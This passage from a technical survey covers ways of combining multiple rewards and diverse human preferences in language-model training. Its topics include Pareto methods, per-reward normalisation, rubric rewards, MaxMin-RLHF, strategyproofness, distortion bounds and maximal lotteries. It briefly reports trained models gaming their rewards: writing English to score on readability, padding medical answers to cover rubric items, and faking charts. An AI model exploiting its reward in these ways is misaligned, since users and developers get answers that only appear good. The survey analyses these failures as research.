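- the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores.

Every rule produced a better model than training on a single preference model. But when GPT-4 Turbo compared the seven resulting models with one another, the differences were indistinguishable from noise.

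This comparison used GPT-2-medium, a weak model even in 2024. Some of the principles were also strongly correlated, and when criteria agree, most rules favour the same answers. A sum and a minimum differ most on answers that do well on nearly every criterion and terribly on one. If such answers are rare, they barely affect an overall win rate, although they may be the ones a developer most wants to prevent. The result is therefore good evidence that the choice of rule matters little for average quality when criteria largely agree, but it shows little about safety failures.

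### Pareto methods

Pareto methods try to avoid fixed weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. Training algorithms usually aim for a weaker property, Pareto stationarity, which holds when some non-negative weights $c_i$ that sum to 1 satisfy

$$\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=0,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for criterion $i$. At such a point, no small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ improves every criterion at a steady rate.

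Older methods look for these weights by comparing full gradients, which have as many entries as the model has parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, an algorithm that takes much less computation. PAMA uses the advantages $A_i$, which measure how much better than expected an output scored on each criterion, and chooses the weights $c_i$ that minimize $\big(\sum_i c_i A_i\big)^2$. When every advantage is positive, the solution puts all the weight on the smallest one. When some are positive and others negative, the weights can make the sum zero.

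PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero before this step, so the combined signal is always the smallest advantage. An output that beats expectations by 3 on helpfulness and by 0.5 on safety gets a signal of 0.5, and an output that falls short on either criterion gets zero. PAMA therefore still aggregates the criteria, by taking the minimum, even though the developer never chooses weights. Doubling one criterion's advantages makes them less likely to be the smallest, so that criterion determines the signal less often, whereas in a sum it would have more influence.

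The convergence guarantee does little to narrow down which trade-off the model will reach, because many policies are Pareto optimal. These include one that always gives the most helpful answer, however dangerous, provided that no equally helpful answer is safer. The guarantee also applies to losses with the negative advantages removed. He and Maghsudi trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write film reviews with positive sentiment and a desired length. PAMA outperformed a fixed weighted sum on both criteria across eight runs. A review can easily be positive at almost any length, so this was not a hard test of conflicting aims.

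### Normalising each reward separately

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt. It computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, developers commonly add them first and normalise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward with the largest variance then dominates. If the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between reward $i$ and the final advantage is

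$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

The effect appeared in a Llama model trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, a simple English sentence, earned a readability score of 0.99.

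Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, which *GDPO* shares, is to normalise each reward within the group before adding:

$$A(y)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i(y)-\mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}.$$

When $K$ uncorrelated rewards are normalised separately and added with equal weights, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage. GPT-4o mini rated the trained Llama model's translations better than the original model's in 36% of cases after ordinary GRPO and in 69% after GRPO with separate normalisation.

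*GDPO* also argues that adding rewards before normalising them discards information, because answers with the same total receive the same advantage regardless of how they earned it. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves this more generally. This isn't obviously a flaw, because answers with the same total are equally good if the weights express what the developer wants. *GDPO* gives the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, and claims that normalising each reward separately would tell them apart. With equal weights it would not, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, so all three answers still receive an advantage of zero.

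*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising each reward separately implicitly weights them. For a pass-or-fail criterion, the weight depends on how many answers pass. In a group of 16 answers, the normalised scores for passing and failing differ by about 2 if eight pass and about 4 if fifteen pass. A formatting rule that the model almost always follows can therefore count twice as much as correctness on a question it gets right half the time. These weights also change as the model learns.

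*What Broke & Why* (2026) includes run logs from four failed attempts to use this kind of normalisation. It attributes two of the failures to a diluted training signal and recommends giving secondary rewards only when an answer is correct. The logs are weak evidence against normalisation, since one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

*GDPO*'s experiments also support such conditions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, halving the weight of a reward for short answers changed the share of overlong answers by less than 1.5 percentage points. The length limit was so much easier to meet than correctness that the model met it first at either weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

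### Adding up a checklist

For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a checklist for a particular prompt, and have a language model judge responses against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each item separately, and the reward is a normalised weighted sum of the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list and gives one score.

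*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a serious failure of the explicit sum. After researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics, its score on a test of rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

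This happens because points from easy items can make up for points missed on hard ones. If a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water have the same weight, the reminder is a much easier way to raise the reward. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

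They then grouped the same items so that a group earned credit only if the answer met all its items. This recovered a third of the loss, whereas cutting the length of answers by 42% recovered almost none. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that void a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. That physician-criteria score is still far below the untrained model's, and a language model, not clinicians, did the scoring.

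Requiring every item also weakens the training signal, because an item affects the reward only when all the others in its group hold. If a group has ten independent items and the model satisfies each one half the time, the first nine all hold in about 0.2% of answers, so the model would rarely learn anything from improving on the tenth. Groups therefore have to be small, or the model has to satisfy the items fairly often already.

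Items with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because the judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some items than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, used true labels to rescale the scores so that satisfying any item raised the expected score equally. In a test with Mistral-7B as the judge, this reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling magnifies noise on items where the judge barely distinguishes success from failure. Without rescaling, those items have less influence, which can be an advantage even if it is unintended.

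### What developers report doing

Developers combine scores using both sums and conditions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes an agent that writes research reports, gives a weight of 0.5 to the rubric, 0.2 each to format and citations, and 0.1 to search. The rubric has the largest weight because, according to the paper, it provides the main signal for grounding content in evidence. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates teaching materials, scores slides as 0.6 times a vision-language model's rating plus 0.4 times a score from geometric rules. The rules went through five versions as the model being trained learned to exploit them, for example by faking charts with styled text.

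*V-Rubrics* (2026) combines weighted partial credit with a veto, so that a confirmed instance of a named pitfall cancels the credit. *AgentOmnia* (2026) reports converting every reward to pass or fail and using rules, rubrics or both, depending on the task. Among the reports on the GLM language models, *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines fixed rules with human and model feedback, and *GLM-5* (2026) blends three kinds of reward to pursue correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows separate normalisation as a setting in TRL, a standard training library.

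### What a criterion's weight means

When a rule adds up people's utilities, equal weights are easy to justify because nobody should count for more than anyone else. This reason doesn't apply to criteria, since nobody is wronged if conciseness counts half as much as accuracy. With equal weights, splitting helpfulness into "relevant" and "useful" could double its influence, even though no one's interests have changed.

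A criterion's weight is easier to understand as an exchange rate. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and conciseness a weight of 1, the developer is willing to lose one point of accuracy to gain more than two points of conciseness. This makes sense only if the points have stable units and the developer would accept any such trade. If no improvement in style could justify dangerous advice, a veto represents that better than a large weight.

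Developers can set the criteria's relative weights by fitting them to people's choices. Williams did this with a logistic regression on human preference data, and the principle against sycophancy received a negative weight because people tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. Williams suggests setting this weight to zero or making it positive. This change relies on a standard other than the recorded preferences and slightly reduces agreement with them, but it may produce a better model.

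*CogEvol* instead weights each way an interactive page can fail by how much it harms a student. These weights have a meaning even if criteria aren't treated as voters, but they still depend on which students the developer considers. A missing image description, for example, harms a blind student far more than a sighted one.

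## What changes when the rewards belong to different groups of people?

When each reward represents a group of people instead of a criterion, its weight determines how much those people count. A low score means that some users get answers they dislike, so a developer can't choose the weights purely by taste. Developers usually identify the groups, fit a reward to each group's comparisons, put the rewards on a common scale, and train one policy to maximise a welfare function of the groups' average rewards.

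*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses this method for datasets that record each labeler's group. In its example, half the population values three answers x, y and z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the developer pools the labels, every pair splits 50–50, and a single reward model scores all three answers equally. With a separate reward for each group, Nash and egalitarian welfare rank the compromise y above x and z, while utilitarian welfare still ranks all three equally. A model that gave x half the time and z the other half would match y on all three measures, because each group would again average 0.5.

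To fit the rewards, Zhong and colleagues assume that every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same features and that the groups' weights share a simple structure, so a group with few labels can benefit from the others' data. They then compute a confidence set of rewards consistent with each group's labels and choose the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets. This pessimism protects against choosing answers that look good only because few people have judged them.

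Pessimism can also change how much a group counts. In the earlier care-home example, C is worth 0.55 to both groups and the egalitarian rule always selects it. Suppose the smaller group has so few labels that each of its utilities could be 0.2 lower than estimated, while the larger group's utilities are known exactly. The pessimistic egalitarian rule would then give B, the smaller group's favourite, in 20% of answers. The utilitarian choice would stay the same, because subtracting 0.2 from all of one group's utilities lowers every answer's total equally.

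*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a reward for each person, or for each cluster of similar people if individuals provide too little data. It combines individual rewards with a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. Alternatively, each labeler can state a probability for every answer, and the developer pools these probabilities. Park and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. Averaging rewards again corresponds to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities.

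### MaxMin-RLHF

An early and influential version of the method is MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group that is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first argue against using a single reward. Pooled training fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters that fit this average and $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that fit group $u$ alone. Then

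$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. The pooled reward therefore fits a group worse when the group is small or unusual. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for that group.

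MaxMin-RLHF calls its theorem on pooled preferences an impossibility result, but the theorem rules out less than the name suggests. It compares the pooled model with a model built for one group alone. No single model, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, can match that standard for two groups that disagree. The theorem shows which group pooling serves badly, but the case for max-min has to rest on the egalitarian principle itself.

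If the groups are unknown, the algorithm looks for them. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the model that gives the user's comparisons the highest probability. It then refits each model to its assigned users and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The training objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

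averaged over prompts before taking the minimum. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

In the large-scale experiments, GPT-4 simulated the users, and the policy was Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. When two groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group supplied ten times as much data as the second, that accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. With equal groups, the clustering step assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, judging first by group 1's standards and then by group 2's. Group 1 is the larger group in the last column.

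| Pair of groups | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Pooling consistently harms the small group across the three pairs, but the benefit of max-min itself is less clear. Since the clustering used equal groups, the fairest comparison is with the middle column, where the second group gains 2 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points.

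*MaxMin-RLHF* is now mostly of historical interest as a training recipe. *MPO* (2025) criticises it as unstable and expensive, because it balances competing objectives and requires several reward models as well as reinforcement learning. *MPO* instead combines preferences after training. This works because the policy that solves the max-min problem is also the best policy for some weighted sum of the group rewards, which makes it a weighted product of the groups' own policies. A developer who already has those policies only needs to find the weights.

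### The scale decides the outcome

Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, but taking their minimum or product requires one. In the first care-home example, A's reward minus B's is +1 for the larger group and −3 for the smaller. The reference policy gives both answers equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The table shows how often the trained model would recommend the care home. For Nash welfare, the policy maximises the logarithm of the welfare minus the KL penalty.

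| How each group's rewards are scaled | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least preferred answer set to 0 | 23% | 57% | 75% |
| Favourite answer set to 0 | 23% | undefined | 25% |
| Average under the reference policy set to 0 | 23% | undefined | 50% |
| Least preferred set to 0, favourite to 1 | 60% | 57% | 50% |

The egalitarian rule gives values from 25% to 75%, although the labels never change. In the first row, the rule even favours the larger group, because the smaller group prefers B so strongly that it reaches the same average reward from far fewer answers.

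Defenders of welfare training can reply that pooling uses a scale too. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result implies that pooling gives everyone the same range of percentiles, whether or not they care equally. A developer who chooses the scale openly can at least give it a meaning. For example, if zero is what each group gets from the reference model, max-min training guarantees in theory that no group does worse than before. On this one prompt, the guarantee leaves the model unchanged, since any move towards one answer hurts some group. Over many prompts, the model has more room to change, because a group that loses on care homes can gain on questions it cares about more.

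### Who counts as a group

Zhong and colleagues take as given the groups, their weights and which of their preferences count. These choices can matter as much as the welfare function. Suppose three groups make up 59%, 39% and 2% of the population, and each values its own favourite answer at 1 and the others at 0. Ignoring the KL penalty, the egalitarian rule gives each favourite a third of the time. If the developer merges the smallest group into another and ignores its separate preference, the other two favourites are each given half the time, so whether the developer recognises a group of 2% changes a third of all answers.

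Weighted Nash welfare is less sensitive than the minimum to how people are divided into groups. It gives the three favourites 59%, 39% and 2% of the time, and splitting a group into two identical halves doesn't change the result. So a developer who is unsure how to define the groups has a reason to prefer it.

The groups may also not reflect stable differences in preference. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that preferences depend on context, that people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, and that finely drawn groups may have too little data. In Ali and colleagues' ratings, people in the same demographic group agreed only modestly, which supports the second point. Clustering people by their choices avoids demographic labels, but the developer still has to pick the number of clusters. Chakraborty and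 colleagues used two because they had simulated two groups.

### What one comparison per person cannot show

Clustering also requires several comparisons from the same person, and preference datasets often omit annotators' identities. If half of all labels favour A over B, everyone may be indifferent and picking at random, or half the population may strongly prefer A and the other half B. One comparison per person gives the same 50–50 split in both cases.

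A developer can distinguish indifferent people from people with strong preferences by asking each person to make comparisons on two similar prompts. Indifferent people will switch sides half the time, while people with strong preferences will rarely switch.

When rewards belong to different groups of people, how they are distributed can affect which answer is best. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Summing the rewards ranks the answers equally, while Nash welfare ranks the first higher. A developer who sees only one comparison per person can't tell which answer is which.

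Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, make this precise in the linear model used earlier, where each person now has a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1. A comparison asks whether $\theta\cdot q \ge 0$, where $q$ is the difference between the two answers' features. Let $Q_1(q)$ be the share of people for whom this holds. The average person is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q_1(q)\,q\big],$$

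where the developer draws $q$ evenly from all directions and $c_d$ is a constant that depends on the number of features $d$. The formula works because the directions that one person approves of are spread evenly around that person's $\theta$, so their average points the same way. The average person is all that a developer needs to maximise the sum of utilities, so one comparison per person is enough for that purpose.

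It is not enough to learn what divides people. Suppose that the two features are guidance and openness again. In one population, half want more guidance and half want less, and nobody cares about openness. In the other, people divide over openness and nobody cares about guidance. Now ask each person two questions:

- whether they prefer an answer with more guidance and more openness to one with less of both;
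- whether they prefer an answer with more guidance and less openness to one with less guidance and more openness.

Each question splits both populations 50–50. But in the population divided over guidance, each person picks either the first answer to both questions or the second answer to both, while in the population divided over openness, each person picks the first answer to one question and the second answer to the other. The developer can see this difference only by keeping each person's two responses together.

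Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of $\theta$. One comparison per person determines the averages of all odd-degree polynomials in $\theta$, such as $\theta_1$ or $\theta_1^3$. Any even-degree polynomial is a sum of products of two odd-degree ones, and two comparisons from the same person determine the averages of those products. One comparison per person is also enough to identify the distribution if people report whether their preference is stronger than a fixed threshold, and almost any threshold works.

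The result depends on strong conditions. Utilities must be linear in the features, and the developer must be able to find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction. Normalising every $\theta$ to length 1 also assumes that people care equally strongly overall. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that without such an assumption, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine even the average reward. The method also needs many people, because the formula for the spread divides by $c_d^2$, which multiplies sampling errors by roughly $2\pi d$, or about 4,800 for 768 features.

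Other kinds of feedback may help with less effort. The survey by Halpern and colleagues mentions asking people to pick the best of three answers and recording how long they take to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers a simpler source of confusion, that forced choices hide ties. A "no preference" button would reveal some of these ties directly.

### Matching the split without naming groups

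Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose a way to represent disagreement when the data contains neither groups nor identities. They train an ensemble of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt and pair of answers,

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the reward functions that score A higher must together carry 60% of the weight. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward function, and can show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random for each request.

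Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt, but a small ensemble can come close. If a developer could copy the reward functions of $k$ randomly drawn annotators, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five annotators would therefore keep the expected squared error to at most 0.01, or an error of about 10 percentage points, whatever the population size.

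The researchers train one reward model at a time, each to fit the disagreement that the earlier ones leave unexplained. They tested ensembles of up to eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to match the observed splits better than any single reward that always predicts that everyone prefers the same answer. This is easy to achieve on contested data. A reward combined with its exact opposite predicts a 50–50 split for every comparison, and even that would do better than the single reward on any dataset where the average majority is below 75%, as it was on two of the four (63% and 74%). Better evidence is that the models in each ensemble ranked new answers differently, so they had not all learned the same preferences.

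A calibrated ensemble might include a reward function that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning functions that do several times worse than the best possible one, with a limited loss of calibration. But the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. Even on the dataset with the most agreement, annotators sided with the majority only 84% of the time, so every reward function must disagree with a random annotator at least 16% of the time. With that much disagreement, the theorem can't guarantee that outliers make up less than about 19% of the ensemble's weight.

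An ensemble that is calibrated on pairs can also have the wrong favourites. In Zhong and colleagues' example, half the population ranks the answers x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. An ensemble that ranks them x, z, y half the time and y, z, x otherwise is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But policies drawn from it would give y, which is nobody's favourite, half the time and would never give z, which is half the population's favourite. The researchers acknowledge that only richer feedback, such as rankings, can fix this.

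### People can misreport

Explicit welfare functions give people a reason to exaggerate their preferences. On the care-home prompt, if members of the larger group chose A over C so consistently that C seemed to be worth 0.46 to them instead of its true value of 0.55, the egalitarian rule would add A in 8% of answers to compensate. The larger group's true utility would rise to 0.59, and the smaller group's would fall to 0.50.

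Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by lying. In the worst case, one liar can make the utilitarian method almost worthless by pretending to care greatly about a feature nobody cares about. They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that every strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare when there are $k$ labelers. Random dictatorship guarantees at least this share when rewards are never negative, because each labeler gets their favourite answer with probability $1/k$.

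Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge labelers for their influence. They assume that a labeler loses utility as the pooled opinion moves away from their own, and that money can offset this loss. In the standard scheme from auction theory, each person pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose three labelers want the model to recommend the care home 70%, 70% and 10% of the time, the developer takes the average, and each labeler's loss is the squared distance between that average and the rate they want. If all three report honestly, the average is 50%. By claiming 0%, the third labeler could lower it to 47% and reduce their loss by 0.026, but their payment would rise by 0.029, so they do better by being honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. The scheme also requires the developer to know how much money would offset a given distance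 for each labeler.

Their own method needs no payments. It estimates each labeler's feature weights, takes the median of each weight across labelers, and chooses a policy pessimistically. If three labelers' weights on guidance are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the third can't change the median by claiming 5, although this would raise the average from 0.5 to 1.9. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeler provides more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best one as both labelers and comparisons increase.

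These guarantees assume that the model can adjust each feature independently. This assumption is doubtful where people disagree most, since an answer that recommends a care home more strongly usually leaves the decision less open. The median can also leave a minority with no influence. If three labelers care only about guidance and two care only about openness, the median weight on openness is zero.

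## What is lost by learning only from comparisons, and do lotteries lose less?

Even when labelers answer honestly, their comparisons may not show which answer would benefit people most in total. Suppose five people compare A, which recommends the care home, with B, which makes no recommendation. One person values A at 1 and B at 0. The other four value A at 0 and B at 0.109. Each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that person's own utilities,

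$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(A)-u_i(B))\big),$$

where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the inverse temperature $\eta$ sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. Let $\eta$ be 4.6, so that someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best one 99% of the time.

The first person picks A in 99% of comparisons and each of the other four picks it in 38%, so A wins exactly half overall. Their utilities add up to 1 for A and 0.44 for B. If we swap each person's utilities for A and B, A still wins half of all comparisons, but B's total utility is 2.3 times A's. A developer who collects one comparison per person can't tell these two populations apart, no matter how many people of each type take part.

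The labels don't reflect the difference because choice probabilities don't change in proportion to utility. The first person cares nine times as much as each of the others, but moves the win rate only four times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues note that win rates can reliably identify the answer with the highest total utility only if choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility. The linear model described earlier avoided this problem by assuming that everyone cares equally.

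Asking each person the same question more than once can help tell the two populations apart, if people answer afresh each time. Two labels per person would still look the same in both populations. With three labels per person, 24% of people would pick A every time in the first population and 19% in the second.

### How much welfare can a rule lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare a rule achieves:

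$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_y W(y)}{W(f)}.$$

Here $W$ is average utility, and the rule $f$ receives unlimited comparisons from that population. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means average utility may be only half of what was achievable.

With only A and B, the developer could hedge by giving each answer half the time, which would reduce the ratio from 2.3 to 1.4. Hedging works less well with more answers. Suppose that there are 100 answers, that the first person values only one of them, and that the other four people value the remaining 99 equally at 0.109. Every win rate is still 50%, so nothing in the data singles out the special answer. Whatever the rule does, some answer gets at most 1% of the probability, and that answer could be the special one. The ratio is then about 2.3 again. By taking this construction to its limit,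 Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large and equals 2.34 when $\eta$ is 4.6.

Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't remove this limit for most familiar rules. If the four people valued their answers very slightly more, the special answer would lose every majority vote while still being worth over twice as much as any other. The bound therefore applies to any rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses every majority vote. Most reasonable voting rules meet this condition.

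Reward-based training without a KL penalty does worse, because it puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Its worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and at most $D(\eta)^2$, which is of order $\eta^2$. At $\eta = 4.6$, the formulas in Gölz and colleagues give a range of 3.1 to 5.5. The Borda winner does well against the average sampled answer, but it may lose to the best answer in a direct comparison. The proof of the upper bound therefore has to compare both answers with the average, and each comparison contributes a factor of $D(\eta)$.

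The KL penalty can make matters worse. Suppose 96% of people value answers x, y and z at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value y at 1 and the rest at 0. On average, x is worth five times as much as y. But suppose annotators nearly always compare x and y with z, which usually beats both. Then y wins 4.9% of its comparisons and x wins 4.6%, so y gets the higher reward. Without a penalty, this mistake would be harmless because training would choose z. But if the reference policy almost never gives z, the penalised model chooses mainly between x and y, and training pushes it towards y, even though 70% of people would pick x.

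Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that the distortion of penalised training can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and can be unbounded if the two outputs in each pair aren't drawn independently. These results depend on annotators comparing answers very different from those the reference policy usually gives. The question is still open for the standard pipeline, where the reference policy produces the pairs.

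All these ratios assume that every labeler has the same $\eta$, so that people who choose more consistently care more, and that utilities have a meaningful zero. If each of the four people in the first example valued both answers 0.5 more, their choices would stay the same, but A would be worth only 1.23 times as much as B.

### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

A single score for each answer can also fail to represent majority preferences. Suppose that 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

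Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward agreeing with every majority exists if and only if the majorities form no cycle. Ordinary training may still fail to find that reward, because it ranks answers by their Borda scores. In the example, it ranks the answers B, A, C, which contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranking A, B, C would contradict only one.

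A maximal lottery gives up on ranking and chooses probabilities instead. It comes from a game in which two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice. If they name $y$ and $z$, the first player wins the majority margin

$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y),$$

and the second player loses the same amount. Players may choose at random. A maximal lottery $p$ is a way of choosing that never loses on average:

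$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and a linear program can find it. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kreweras introduced the idea and Fishburn developed it systematically.

If the three groups in the example were equally large, every margin in the cycle would be 1/3. C beats A and A beats B, so to avoid losing on average to an opponent who always names A, the lottery must give C at least as much probability as B. Against an opponent who always names B, it needs $p(A) \ge p(C)$, and against one who always names C, it needs $p(B) \ge p(A)$. All three conditions hold only if each answer has a probability of one third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

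With the actual group sizes, the margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Reward training without a penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The lottery gives every group's favourite some probability, but not in proportion to its support. B is the favourite of more people than C is, but the lottery picks B less often because the contest between A and C is the closest of the three.

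### How often do cycles occur?

Liu and colleagues show that when at least three labelers rank answers more or less at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers $n$ grows. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero, at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three labelers. Cycles are much rarer with only three answers. Three labelers who rank them completely at random produce a cycle with probability 1/18.

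These are calculations from a model, not measurements. The model allows some rankings to be likelier than others, but only within fixed limits. Real labelers have more in common than those limits allow, since nearly all of them prefer a correct answer to an incoherent one. If they disagree only about how directive the advice should be, their preferences may be single-peaked, which would rule out majority cycles. A cycle among poor answers also doesn't affect the lottery if one good answer beats them all.

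*Beyond Arrow* (2026) counts majority cycles in real data, with benchmark metrics as the voters and language models as the candidates. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The search was designed to find any cycle that existed. It tried every set of three metrics from a list of six, which mixed accuracy with running time and output length, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle. The aims of people judging the same answers are more alike than accuracy and speed are, so the figure is weak evidence of how often annotators' judgements form cycles. There seems to be no published count of how often majority cycles occur in human judgements of language-model answers, so it is hard to say how much a method gains by handling them well.

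### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea of a maximal lottery to language models. Instead of a reward model, they train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then play against each other, and the method looks for

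$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. For a single prompt, with no restriction on the policies, $\pi^*$ is the maximal lottery.

The "Nash" in Nash learning refers to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The players here are two policies, not groups of people bargaining with each other. The name has nothing to do with Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities. With the utilities in the earlier care-home table, weighted Nash welfare gave the compromise C in 89% of answers, whereas Nash learning would give A every time, because A wins every majority vote.

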